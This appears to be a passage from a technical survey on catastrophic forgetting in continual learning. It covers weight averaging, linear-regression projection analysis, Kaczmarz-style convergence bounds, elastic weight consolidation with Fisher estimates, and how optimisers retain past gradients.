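Lee and Storkey reduced forgetting by averaging the weights saved at the end of each chunk. If θ_t is the full set of weights after chunk t, the average after k chunks is

θ_mean = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_k) / k

Training continues from the ordinary weights θ_k, and the average is used only to make predictions. The average includes the batch normalisation statistics. It can be updated after each chunk, so it requires only one extra copy of the network.

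A simplified model shows why averaging the saved weights might help. Suppose each set of weights is θ_t = c + e_t, where c is common to all and e_t is specific to chunk t. After k chunks, the final weights contain e_k but none of the earlier chunk-specific parts, while the average contains c plus 1/k of every e_t. If the chunk-specific parts point in unrelated directions, their average after 50 chunks is about a seventh the size of a single one. In a real network, the common part also changes during training, and averaging works only if the loss stays low between the saved weights. Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) note in *Task Vector Descent* that this is more likely when the weights come from the same training run.

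At the smallest chunk size tested on each dataset, averaging raised accuracy by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10, 8.2 on CIFAR-100 and 11.7 on Tiny ImageNet. With 50 chunks, the averaged network stayed more accurate on old chunks than on the test set long after training on them, so it retained some information specific to those chunks. But with small chunks it was still far less accurate than a network trained on all the data at once.

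Lee and Storkey also tried an exponential moving average:

θ_EMA,k = α·θ_EMA,k−1 + (1 − α)·θ_k

A chunk's influence halves after about three more chunks with α = 0.8 and after about 14 with α = 0.95. The plain mean was as good or better at nearly all chunk sizes, as one would expect if the older weights still hold useful information.

Some of the gain may not come from reduced forgetting. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) found that averaging also speeds up ordinary training and slightly improves accuracy on new data, across seven combinations of network and dataset. Lee and Storkey's comparison cannot separate this general benefit from reduced forgetting, because a run with all the data in one chunk saves only one set of weights, which leaves nothing to average. Averaging weights saved every 1,600 steps in an ordinary run would provide the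 missing comparison. Still, gains of 8 to 12 points are much larger than the slight improvement Ajroldi and colleagues found, and the higher accuracy on old chunks is direct evidence of less forgetting.

### Averaging when the distribution changes

Averaging also helped when each task had different classes. Lee and Storkey combined it with four continual-learning methods that could each store 100 images. In class-incremental tests, the network chooses among all the classes it has seen. In task-incremental tests, it is given each image's task and chooses only among that task's classes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for two of the methods, with the final weights and with the averaged weights.

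| | Class-incremental, final | Class-incremental, averaged | Task-incremental, final | Task-incremental, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DER++, CIFAR-100 | 16.3 | 23.5 | 58.9 | 72.5 |
| ER, CIFAR-100 | 11.8 | 24.2 | 57.8 | 70.1 |
| DER++, Tiny ImageNet | 11.1 | 12.4 | 34.3 | 49.5 |
| ER, Tiny ImageNet | 8.4 | 12.3 | 31.7 | 46.7 |

Averaging reduced accuracy in two class-incremental cases, DER++ on CIFAR-10 and GSS (which selects varied examples to store) on Tiny ImageNet, probably because the average includes weights from before the network had seen the later classes. Lee and Storkey suggest testing the averaged and unaveraged weights on validation data and using whichever set does better.

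Their average does not affect training. In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) instead periodically averaged the current weights with those from the start of the task, and continued training from the result. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, first on mathematics and then on law. Compared with averaging only once at the end, this method gave about the same accuracy in mathematics and 2 points more in law.

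On a sequence of four text-classification tasks, the same method reached 79.9 per cent accuracy with the larger Qwen3-14B, compared with 78.6 for replay. Replay-based methods could do better with smaller models. When Kleiman and colleagues updated all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B, combining averaging and replay gave 79.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.4 for averaging alone and 78.8 for replay alone.

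In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) found that as networks stored more old examples, they forgot less but became less accurate on new tasks. Their method therefore keeps a running average of the weights and resets the weights that contribute least to learning the new task.

Baumann and colleagues tested how the benefit depends on the time spent on one body of data. They trained GPT-2, an older language model, on text from ten domains, with L consecutive mini-batches from one domain before a switch to another. At each switch, they kept only a fraction λ of the change in the weights:

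θ_next = θ_start + λ·(θ_end − θ_start)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary training. With L = 512, the average improvement across domains was 0.386 bits per token at λ = 1 and 0.463 at λ = 0.6. Lowering the learning rate by the same factor gave only 0.412, so smaller steps alone do not explain the benefit. With L = 1, keeping the full change (λ = 1) worked best. If subset reselection behaves similarly, partial updates would help more at R = 20 than at R = 1. But the ten domains differ in content, so the benefit may be smaller for random subsets of one dataset, which move the weights in more similar directions.

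## Linear regression fitted to one subset at a time

The chunking experiments show that a network forgets random subsets of one dataset, but deep networks are too complicated for us to explain exactly why. Linear regression also forgets, and we can calculate exactly how much with a little geometry. The same geometry shows which curvature information would prevent the forgetting and which would make no difference.

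### Training to convergence is a projection

A linear model with weights w predicts w·x for an input x, which is the sum of each entry of x times its weight. If a subset's inputs are the rows of a matrix X and its targets form a vector y, the loss is ½‖Xw − y‖² and its gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y). This gradient is the sum of the subset's inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it, so gradient descent can change the weights only by adding multiples of those inputs.

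A subset with fewer independent examples than the model has weights is underdetermined, which means that infinitely many weight settings fit it perfectly. Gradient descent run to convergence ends at the one nearest to its starting point. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, write the result as

w_new = w_old + X⁺(y − Xw_old)

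where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The solutions form a line, a plane or a flat surface of higher dimension, and training moves the weights perpendicularly onto it. This is a projection.

If training converges, it reaches the same endpoint even when a coreset method weights some examples more heavily than others, because weighting an example 40 times as heavily changes neither the direction of its gradient nor the set of solutions. However, large weights can make training diverge. For example, if an input of length 1 has a weight of 40 and is alone in its mini-batch, each step at a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies its error by 1 − 0.1 × 40 = −3. Uneven coreset weights can therefore cause instability in this model, but forgetting can occur without them.

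### Two subsets and two weights

Subset A contains one example, with input (1, 0) and target 1, and subset B contains another, with input (0.8, 0.6) and target 1.4. Only the weights (1, 1) fit both. The model's weights start at zero, and it trains to convergence on A, then B, then A again, then B again.

| Trained on | Weights | Squared error on A | Squared error on B | Distance to (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
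| Nothing yet | (0, 0) | 1 | 1.96 | 1.41 |
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.360 | 1.00 |
| B | (1.48, 0.36) | 0.230 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A | (1, 0.36) | 0 | 0.147 | 0.64 |
| B | (1.31, 0.59) | 0.094 | 0 | 0.51 |

After training on A, the model predicts 0.8 for B, which is 0.6 too low. The smallest weight change that corrects this is 0.6 times B's input, or (0.48, 0.36). The first component of this change introduces an error in the prediction for A. The same thing happens one cycle later, but the squared error on A rises to only 0.094.

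The weights get closer to (1, 1) every time, even when the error on A rises. If test inputs have length 1 and are equally likely to point in any direction, the average squared error is half the squared distance from the weights to (1, 1). Training on B for the first time therefore lowers the test error from 0.50 to 0.32 while raising the error on A from 0 to 0.23. In Lee and Storkey's networks, accuracy on old chunks also fell as test accuracy rose.

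The amount of forgetting depends on the angle between the two inputs. If c is the cosine of this angle, the squared error on A after n cycles is

(1 − c²) × c^(4n−2)

After one cycle, the error is largest, at 0.25, when the inputs are 45 degrees apart. Inputs 10 degrees apart give an error of only 0.029 after one cycle, but it is still 0.017 after ten, when the error in the worked example (c = 0.8) is below 0.0001. Evron and colleagues prove that, for larger subsets too, moderately similar subsets cause the most forgetting after one cycle and very similar ones cause the most after many. Training on two subsets is guaranteed to cause no forgetting, whatever the targets, only if every angle between the directions that their inputs span is either 0 or 90 degrees.

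### Random subsets in a large model

The calculation also works for many random subsets. Suppose that inputs point in random directions, that one set of weights w* fits all the data, and that each subset has a tenth as many examples as the model has weights. Each projection then removes a tenth of the squared distance to w* on average, so the test error also falls by a tenth. After j further subsets, the expected error on an old subset is

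0.9^j × (1 − 0.9^j)

times the test error at the moment when the model finished training on it.

| Further subsets | Test error | Error on the old subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The error on the old subset peaks after about seven further subsets, at roughly half the test error. It then falls more slowly than the test error, and after about 20 subsets the model does hardly any better on the old examples than on new ones. The same was eventually true of Lee and Storkey's networks.

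The old subset's error falls even though the model never trains on it again, because each new subset moves the weights towards w*, which fits the old examples too. This may be why accuracy recovered on the images that CREST had permanently excluded. But some real images are mislabelled or unusual, and training on other images does not help to predict their labels, so a network might not recover its accuracy on them in this way.

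### What protects the earlier subset

Using curvature in the update does not by itself prevent the forgetting. The Hessian of a subset's loss is XᵀX. For B this is the matrix with rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36), which is singular, so a Newton step has to use the pseudo-inverse. At (1, 0), B's gradient is (−0.48, −0.36). Multiplying it by the pseudo-inverse leaves it unchanged, because the curvature along B's input is exactly 1. The Newton step therefore reaches (1.48, 0.36), the same point as gradient descent, in one step instead of dozens, and the error on A is again 0.230. The two methods end at the same point for every underdetermined subset, since (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ equals X⁺.

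The result changes if the model keeps A's Hessian, which has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The sum of the two Hessians has rows (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36), and is invertible. Multiplying B's gradient by the inverse and subtracting the result from the weights moves them from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The error on A stays at zero. The step needs no data from A, because A's gradient is zero once the model has fitted A.

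Recursive least squares fits a linear regression one example at a time. *Mathematics of Continual Learning* (Peng and Vidal, 2025) traces the method to Gauss and describes its use in signal processing.

1. Start with the weights at zero and a matrix H equal to a small number times the identity matrix, so that H has an inverse.
2. For each new example, add its curvature x·xᵀ to H.
3. Move the weights by H⁻¹x times the difference between the target and the prediction.

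With a starting value of 0.01, the method reaches (1.003, 0.969) after fitting B, and its squared error on A is about 0.00001. As the starting value approaches zero, the result approaches (1, 1).

Gradient descent changes the weights as little as possible; in the example it moves them a distance of 0.6 and disturbs the fit to A. Recursive least squares instead changes the old predictions as little as possible, moving the weights a distance of 1 in a direction that has no effect on A. Its protection against forgetting comes from curvature accumulated over earlier data. AdaCore uses curvature only to choose examples and then trains on them by SGD, so in this model it could reduce forgetting only by choosing a subset whose inputs cover A's direction as well as B's.

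Other records of A would work equally well here. Orthogonal gradient descent, which *ORFit* (2022) relates to recursive least squares, stores the directions in which moving the weights would change the old predictions, and moves the weights only at right angles to them. In the example, it keeps the first weight at 1 and adjusts the second, reaching (1, 1). The affine projection algorithm, which Peng and Vidal compare to replay, stores some past examples and fits both them and the new one exactly. Storing A's single example also leads to (1, 1).

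Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, note that storing the full curvature (the Hessian) of earlier tasks guarantees zero error on all of them, but may need memory proportional to the square of the number of weights. The guarantee holds only if one set of weights fits every task. Peng and Vidal warn that if the tasks have very different solutions, recursive least squares may estimate all of them poorly.

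### How the interval changes the swing

So far the model has trained to convergence on each subset, as if the reselection interval were very long. Stopping earlier can help. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step on B removes a tenth of the remaining error on B. Starting from (1, 0), the combined squared error on A and B falls from 0.36 to 0.14 after nine steps, then rises to 0.23 as training converges.

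A model with one weight shows the effect of the interval more directly. Suppose one subset has the loss ½(w − 1)² and the other has ½(w + 1)², so that they want w = +1 and w = −1. The best compromise is w = 0. Training for K steps at a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the distance to the current target by c = 0.9^K. After many changes of subset, the weight settles into a regular swing between +a and −a. Starting at −a and training towards +1 must then end at +a:

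a = 1 − (1 + a)c, which gives a = (1 − c)/(1 + c)

| Steps per subset (K) | Swing (a) | Loss on the subset just used | Loss on the other subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 1.59 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.98 |

With one step per subset, the weight stays close to the compromise, but with 50 steps it fits each subset almost perfectly and forgets the other almost completely. The average of the weights at the two ends of the swing is 0 for every K, which is one reason averaging saved weights can work. If recursive least squares treated each subset as one example, it would return the mean of the targets so far (1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5, ...), which approaches 0 instead of settling into a swing.

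A lower learning rate has nearly the same effect as a shorter interval. Training for 100 steps per subset at a rate of 0.01 produces a swing of 0.46, compared with 0.48 for 10 steps at 0.1. Drops should therefore become smaller when a schedule cuts the learning rate but keeps the interval fixed.

The best weights for random subsets of one dataset differ much less than +1 and −1 do. If individual targets vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the best weight for a random subset of 5,000 examples is typically within about 0.014 of zero, so even a very long interval does little harm. Long intervals become harmful when a model has enough weights to fit each subset differently, as large networks do.

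### Cyclic, random and arbitrary orders

How much a model forgets over many subsets depends on their order. Evron and colleagues derived bounds for the worst possible data under four assumptions:

- The model starts at zero and trains to convergence on each subset.
- Each subset has fewer independent examples than the model has weights.
- One set of weights, of length at most 1, fits all the subsets.
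- The data have a limited scale, with no singular value of any X above 1.

They define forgetting as the squared error on a subset, averaged over all k subsets used so far. Under these assumptions it cannot exceed 1.

If the order is arbitrary and each subset appears once, forgetting can come within about 1/√k of that maximum. Gradual change makes this possible. Suppose 100 single-example subsets have inputs that turn from 0 to 90 degrees in equal steps. Each projection is then so small that together they may shorten the distance to the joint solution by only about 1 per cent. But the last input is at right angles to the first, so nearly all the remaining distance can appear as error on the first subset. Evron and colleagues get close to the maximum average by placing most of the inputs near the first one.

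Repeating the subsets in a fixed cycle prevents this. For two subsets, the worst-case forgetting after k rounds of training is about 1/(2e(k − 1)), where e is 2.718. For T subsets, with T at least 3 and more than T cycles, it is at least T²/(24ek) and at most the smaller of

T²/√k and T²(d − r)/(2k)

where d is the number of weights and r is the largest number of independent examples in any subset. The range between these limits is wide. With ten subsets in 20 cycles, k is 200, the lower limit is 0.008 and the upper limits exceed 1, so they say nothing. The bound T²/√k falls below 1 only after 1,000 cycles.

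When each subset is an independent random draw, the expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k, where r is now the average number of independent examples. This bound does not increase with T, but it does increase with the number of weights, so it is of little use for models with millions of weights.

Evron and colleagues bound the forgetting because no such bound exists for the distance to the joint solution. If two inputs are almost parallel, each projection barely moves the weights, which can stay far from the joint solution for arbitrarily long. The errors are small, however, because weights that fit one input nearly fit the other.

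### Kaczmarz's method and the later bounds

A method that Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations uses the same projections. It takes one equation at a time and moves to the nearest point that satisfies that equation. Training to convergence on a subset of one example is equivalent to one of these steps, and a larger subset corresponds to a block of equations.

The classical Kaczmarz method goes through the equations in a fixed cycle. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) shows how its speed depends on the correlations between equations and on their order. If all the inputs are at right angles to one another, or all parallel, one cycle is enough. The bounds also explain why a fixed cycle converges faster than drawing equations at random when the correlations are weak.

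For random draws, the main advance was to treat training on each subset as a single step of SGD. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) prove that training to convergence on one subset equals one SGD step of size 1 on a different loss, which is half the squared distance from the weights to that subset's solutions. Toneva and colleagues suggested treating each mini-batch as a small task, and in linear regression the reverse holds exactly, with each task acting as one mini-batch.

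Pythagoras's theorem then limits the total error. When the weights move perpendicularly onto a solution set, their squared distance to the joint solution falls by the square of the distance moved. In the worked example, the squared distance falls from 2 to 1, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.26. Each fall equals the squared error on the next subset just before training on it. These squared errors therefore add up to at most 2, and over k subsets they average at most 2/k. The error at the end of training might be larger than this average, so showing that it is about as small is the difficult part.

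Evron and colleagues (2025) gave the first bound for random draws that depends on neither the number of weights nor the number of subsets. It is proportional to 1/k^(1/4). They proved the same rate for subsets in random order without repetition, which shows that a random order alone can prevent catastrophic forgetting in a long enough sequence. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) improved the rate for random draws with repetition to 1/k^(3/4).

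Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, then proved a rate of 1/k, which is the best possible. Two AI models produced the proof. Gemini Deep Think suggested a connection with operator theory, and ChatGPT Pro completed the argument. The proof leaves out one of k + 1 random projections. Whichever one is missing, the remaining k have the same distribution as an ordinary run of length k, so the expected error after k steps is an average over the k + 1 possible omissions. The proof shows that the total effect of these omissions is bounded by a constant, and dividing that constant by k + 1 gives the rate.

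In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, Schliserman and Koren (2026) apply a simpler proof directly to forgetting. They measure forgetting as half the squared distance to each earlier subset's solutions, averaged over those subsets, and show that its expected value is at most 10D²/k, where D is the initial distance to a joint solution.

Levinstein and colleagues had reached the same rate a year earlier by limiting the training on each subset. With a fixed number of steps per subset, chosen according to the length of the run, their bound is proportional to (log k)/k. If the learning rate times the largest curvature is 0.1, their formula gives about five steps per subset for a run of ten subsets and about two for a run of 100. The bound improves to 1/k if the number of steps falls steadily over the run, or if training instead uses an increasing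 penalty on changes to the weights. They left open whether such limits were necessary, and the 2026 proofs show that training to convergence achieves the same rate without them.

| Year | Order of subsets | Training on each subset | Bound, without constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Fixed cycle of T | To convergence | T²/√k or T²(d − r)/k |
| 2022 | Random, with repetition | To convergence | (d − r)/k |
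| 2025 | Random, with repetition | To convergence | 1/k^(1/4) |
| 2025 | Random, no repetition | To convergence | 1/k^(1/4) |
| 2025 | Random, with repetition | Fixed number of steps | (log k)/k |
| 2025 | Random, with repetition | Decreasing number of steps | 1/k |
| 2026 | Random, with repetition | To convergence | 1/k |

All of these bounds assume that one set of weights fits every subset, and they are informative only for long runs. Schliserman and Koren's measure cannot exceed D²/2, so their bound adds information only after more than 20 subsets. The AdaCore experiment with the visible drops probably used ten. For subsets that never return, the constant in the 2025 bound is 7, and the bound becomes informative only after more than 38,000 subsets, so it is compatible with the heavy forgetting that Lee and Storkey found with 50 chunks.

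Gradient-based selection chooses subsets according to the current errors, so it resembles a greedy order more than a random one. The random-order bounds therefore do not automatically apply to CRAIG or AdaCore. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) examines orders in which each task is as different as possible from the one before. Such an order can fail catastrophically if each task appears only once, but with repetition the loss falls at least as fast as 1/k^(1/3).

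### What does not carry over to deep networks

Projection brings a linear model closer to every joint solution because the solutions of each subset form a flat surface. In a deep network, each subset's solutions form a curved set, sometimes in separate pieces. For example, a model that multiplies two weights, u and v, might fit one subset only when uv = 1. From (−0.1, −0.1), the nearest solution is (−1, −1). If only (1, 1) also fits the other data, moving to (−1, −1) nearly doubles the distance to the joint solution.

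In *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) study networks whose output scales with a power of their weights, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. They show that training on a sequence of classification tasks, with a very weak penalty on changes to the weights, still amounts to a series of projections. But the projections need not lead to a joint solution, even when one exists. In one of their examples, a model with four weights forgets catastrophically when trained on two tasks. They guarantee convergence only when training starts close enough to a joint solution and the network also meets certain smoothness conditions.

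Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models during training, and the linear results then apply approximately. Ordinary networks change their internal features as they learn, so the weight directions that affect their outputs on an old subset also change. A stored Hessian stays accurate in linear regression because the Hessian is the same at all weights. In a deep network, it describes the loss only near the weights where it was measured, so it can protect the old subset less well as training continues.

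## Curvature in the optimiser and in penalties on the weights

In linear regression, Newton's method causes exactly as much forgetting as gradient descent, while recursive least squares, which accumulates the curvature of earlier data, causes almost none. In deep networks, likewise, an optimiser can use curvature to fit the new data faster, and a penalty can use it to keep the weights close to values that suit the old data. Direct comparisons provide little evidence that first-order optimisers as a class cause more forgetting than those that use curvature. Shampoo, an optimiser that approximates curvature, did better than SGD and Adam on small digit tasks, but the first-order optimisers differ just as clearly among themselves.

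### The cost of moving away from a minimum

Suppose a network has finished training on some old data, and training on new data then moves its weights from w to w + δ. If L is the loss on the old data and H is its Hessian at w, a Taylor expansion gives

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·δ + ½δᵀHδ

At a minimum the gradient ∇L(w) is zero, so the old loss rises by about ½δᵀHδ. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, define forgetting as this rise and bound it:

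½δᵀHδ ≤ ½λ_max‖δ‖²

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the sharpest direction.

If a model has two weights, with a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, moving the first weight by 0.5 raises the old loss by ½ × 10 × 0.5² = 1.25. Moving the second by the same amount raises it by 0.0125, a hundredth as much. In linear regression the estimate is exact. When the model in the earlier example trained on B, it moved by (0.48, 0.36), and A's curvature was 1 along the first weight and 0 along the second. The estimate is ½ × 0.48² = 0.115, which is half the squared error of 0.230 on A.

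The bound can greatly overstate forgetting in a large network, because it applies the curvature of the sharpest direction to the whole move. Suppose a network has a million weights, and the curvature of its loss is 10 in ten directions and 0.001 in all the others. The average curvature along a random direction is then about 0.0011, so the bound overstates the expected forgetting from a random move by a factor of about 9,000. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the whole set of eigenvalues matters more than the largest.

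Two random subsets of one dataset probably share their sharpest directions, since the Hessian of the loss on each subset approximates the Hessian on the full dataset. Moving the weights far along one of these directions would usually raise the loss on the new subset too, so training on the new subset already limits such movement to some extent. Forgetting would then come mostly from movement along directions that affect the loss on particular images in the old subset, and a curvature estimate has to capture those directions to be of much use.

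### Flatter minima and shorter moves

The bound suggests lowering the curvature where training on the old data ends, or reducing how far the weights move afterwards. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to do both with ordinary training settings. Their "stable" settings included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a learning rate that starts high and then falls. Their "plastic" settings had neither. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained networks on two tasks from Permuted MNIST, in which each task rearranges the pixels of the digits in a different fixed order.

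| Settings for task 1 | Settings for task 2 | Forgetting of task 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.4 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.5 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.8 |
| Stable | Stable | 1.6 |

The settings for the first task made the bigger difference, as the estimate predicts if those settings lower H. But they also tend to keep the weights small, which brings the solutions closer together, so the table doesn't separate the effect of curvature from the effect of distance.

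*Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) found that wider networks forgot less and moved a shorter relative distance from the first task's solution, which seems to explain part of the advantage of large networks. Curvature also predicted forgetting in language models in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024), where the largest eigenvalue after training on a task accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in how much of that task the models later forgot. The eigenvalues came from only 50 training examples per task, and because this is a correlation across tasks, the sharper tasks may have been harder to retain for other reasons.

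A first-order optimiser can limit forgetting without finding flat minima if the tasks barely interfere. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that plain gradient descent can reduce forgetting to an arbitrarily small amount in sufficiently wide networks when the data have little noise and the tasks' clusters are at right angles to one another. The result doesn't cover random subsets of one dataset, because they overlap heavily.

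### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, adds the quadratic estimate to the loss on the new data:

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of weight i after training on the old data, F_i measures how important that weight was to the old data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on important weights. The optimiser can still be SGD, because all the curvature information is in the loss.

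F_i is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which EWC uses in place of the Hessian. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the usual formula:

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)²

where p(y | x, θ) is the probability the network gives to label y for input x. When the network's probabilities match the data, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of the loss, but computing it takes only first derivatives.

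*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) also gives a Bayesian derivation of the penalty. A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior distribution of the weights given the old data with a Gaussian centred on θ*. The negative logarithm of this Gaussian is ½(θ − θ*)ᵀF(θ − θ*) plus a constant. Adding the new data's loss gives EWC, with λ as an extra hyperparameter.

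When the network has fitted a subset closely, the size of F depends heavily on how researchers compute it. Suppose a network choosing between two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. The squared gradient with respect to the network's final score, computed with the true label, is (1 − 0.99)² = 0.0001. The exact Fisher information averages over both labels, weighted by the network's probabilities, which gives 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099, about 100 times as large. After 20 epochs on the same 5,000 images, the version based on true labels would give most of them almost no protection. Increasing λ would strengthen the whole penalty, but the few images that the network still gets wrong would dominate it.

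*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) found several versions of this calculation in use and notes that the original EWC paper doesn't specify one. The most common version is cruder than the true-label version. Computing F differently could therefore probably improve many published EWC results, so a poor result for EWC is weaker evidence against curvature penalties than it looks.

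EWC remains a standard baseline, but it has succeeded mostly on task-incremental problems, where the network is given each image's task label. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) tested it only on these problems because earlier work had found that it does poorly when the classes or the kind of input change without such a label. Subset reselection has no task labels either. The most direct evidence on how EWC would perform there is Lee and Storkey's finding that it did no better than plain SGD on random chunks of one dataset.

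### Weights that interact

A diagonal estimate penalises changes to each weight separately and ignores how they combine. Suppose the old data consist of one example with input (0.71, 0.71), so that H has 0.5 in all four entries. Moving the weights by (0.1, −0.1) leaves the prediction unchanged, while moving them by (0.1, 0.1) raises the loss by 0.01. The diagonal estimate of the increase is 0.005 for both moves, so it penalises the first although it is harmless, and gives only half the true increase for the second.

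Kronecker-factored Laplace penalties keep many of these interactions at a manageable size. Consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, and let s be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is sxᵀ, so the layer's Fisher matrix is an average of products of entries of x and s. The approximation treats x and s as independent:

F ≈ A ⊗ G

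Here A is the average of xxᵀ, G is the average of ssᵀ, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its full Fisher matrix has about 69 billion entries. A and G together have 524,288 entries, only twice as many as the diagonal. In linear regression with one output, A is the full Hessian and G is 1, so the penalty is exact and distinguishes the two moves above.

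A and G describe one layer at a time, so they miss interactions between layers. A rank-1 approximation of the Fisher matrix covers all the weights at once, but it penalises movement in only one direction. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* argues that this approximation is good for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

Natural-gradient variants put the old curvature into the update instead of the loss. The ordinary natural gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse Fisher matrix of the data in use, so after a change of subset it adapts to the new one. A variant for continual learning uses the old data's Fisher matrix. To find the step δ that best trades progress on the new data against damage to the old, it minimises

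g_new·δ + (1/2η) δᵀF_old δ

which gives δ = −η F_old⁻¹ g_new. The step is long where the old loss is flat and short where it is sharp.

In the two-weight regression, adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry of A's curvature matrix makes it invertible. Training on B with this matrix moves the weights from (1, 0) to about (1.01, 0.98) and gives a squared error on A of 0.0002, compared with 0.230 when the update uses B's own curvature. Unlike EWC, the natural-gradient variant doesn't pull the weights back towards the old solution, so enough small steps can still move them far from it.

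### Penalties that build up

EWC usually adds one penalty for each earlier task:

(λ/2) Σ_k (θ − θ*_k)ᵀF_k(θ − θ*_k)

where k runs over the earlier tasks. *SLE-FNO* (2026), which applies continual learning to networks that model physical systems, notes that this requires storing a set of Fisher values for each task and that large values can slow later learning.

Suppose each subset has the loss ½(w − c)², with its own best value c, and set F and λ to 1. After training on three subsets, the weight is

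w₃ = c₁/2 + c₂/6 + c₃/3

The first subset counts three times as much as the second, because it also influenced the weight on which the second penalty is centred. Centring a single penalty on the latest weight and summing the curvatures gives each subset an equal influence of one third, without keeping a separate record for each. The Bayesian derivation supports this method, since in it the latest distribution summarises everything before it.

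In both versions, subset number t has a weight of only 1/t. A 200-epoch run with R = 20 has ten subsets, so the last one has a weight of 1/10, compared with 1/200 when R = 1. *NORACL* (2026) derives the same kind of decline for EWC, in which the share of new information that a fixed-size network can store falls as a power of the number of tasks.

Weighting all the penalties equally is ideal when the loss is quadratic, because the model ends at the average it would have learnt from all the data. But in a deep network, the first penalties hold the weights near an undertrained solution. After 20 epochs on a tenth of CIFAR-10, the gradient on that subset may be close to zero, but the gradient on the full dataset is not, and further training should change the weights a lot. The penalty resists these useful changes as well as those that cause forgetting. Shrinking older penalties at each change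 of subset would let the network learn more from new data, but would protect older subsets less.

Large moves make the estimate itself unreliable. Suppose the earlier model that multiplies two weights, u and v, has loss ½(uv − 1)² on the old data and training has reached (1, 1). The loss has no curvature in the direction (1, −1), so the estimate for any move in that direction is zero. Moving to (1.1, 0.9) raises the loss by only 0.00005, but moving to (2, 0) raises it by 0.5. A full Hessian would not help, because the flat direction changes as the weights move. In the experiment where accuracy visibly fell, the first subset changes came at the highest learning rate, where the estimate is likely to be least accurate.

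### What an optimiser retains from the old subset

Optimisers also keep records of past gradients, and some use these records to estimate curvature roughly. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis give the half-life of momentum as log 0.5 / log β steps, where β is the fraction of the old record that each step keeps. The same formula applies to Adam.

| Optimiser | Record | Half-life in steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
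| SGD with momentum (β = 0.9) | Gradients | 7 |
| Muon (β = 0.95) | Gradients | 14 |
| Adam (β = 0.98 for squares) | Squared gradients | 34 |
| Adam (β = 0.999 for squares) | Squared gradients | 693 |
| Shampoo, SOAP, K-FAC | Matrices that combine gradients or layer inputs | Depends on the settings |

Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of that weight's average squared gradient. AdamW does the same but applies weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, as a separate step. Muon adjusts each matrix of updates to have the same strength in every direction it covers, without estimating curvature. Shampoo and K-FAC use matrices that capture some interactions between weights, and SOAP applies Adam's rule in coordinates derived from Shampoo's matrices. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) stores no statistics of its own between steps. At each step it moves a short distance uphill,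 computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original weights, which favours flat minima.

With β = 0.999, two thirds of the value that Adam's running average of squared gradients had before a subset change would remain 400 steps later, at the end of a 20-epoch interval. But squared gradients are small on images the network has learnt. If those from the new subset are 100 times as large, they make up half of the average after only ten steps. The old subset soon has little influence on the step sizes, even though its contribution decays slowly.

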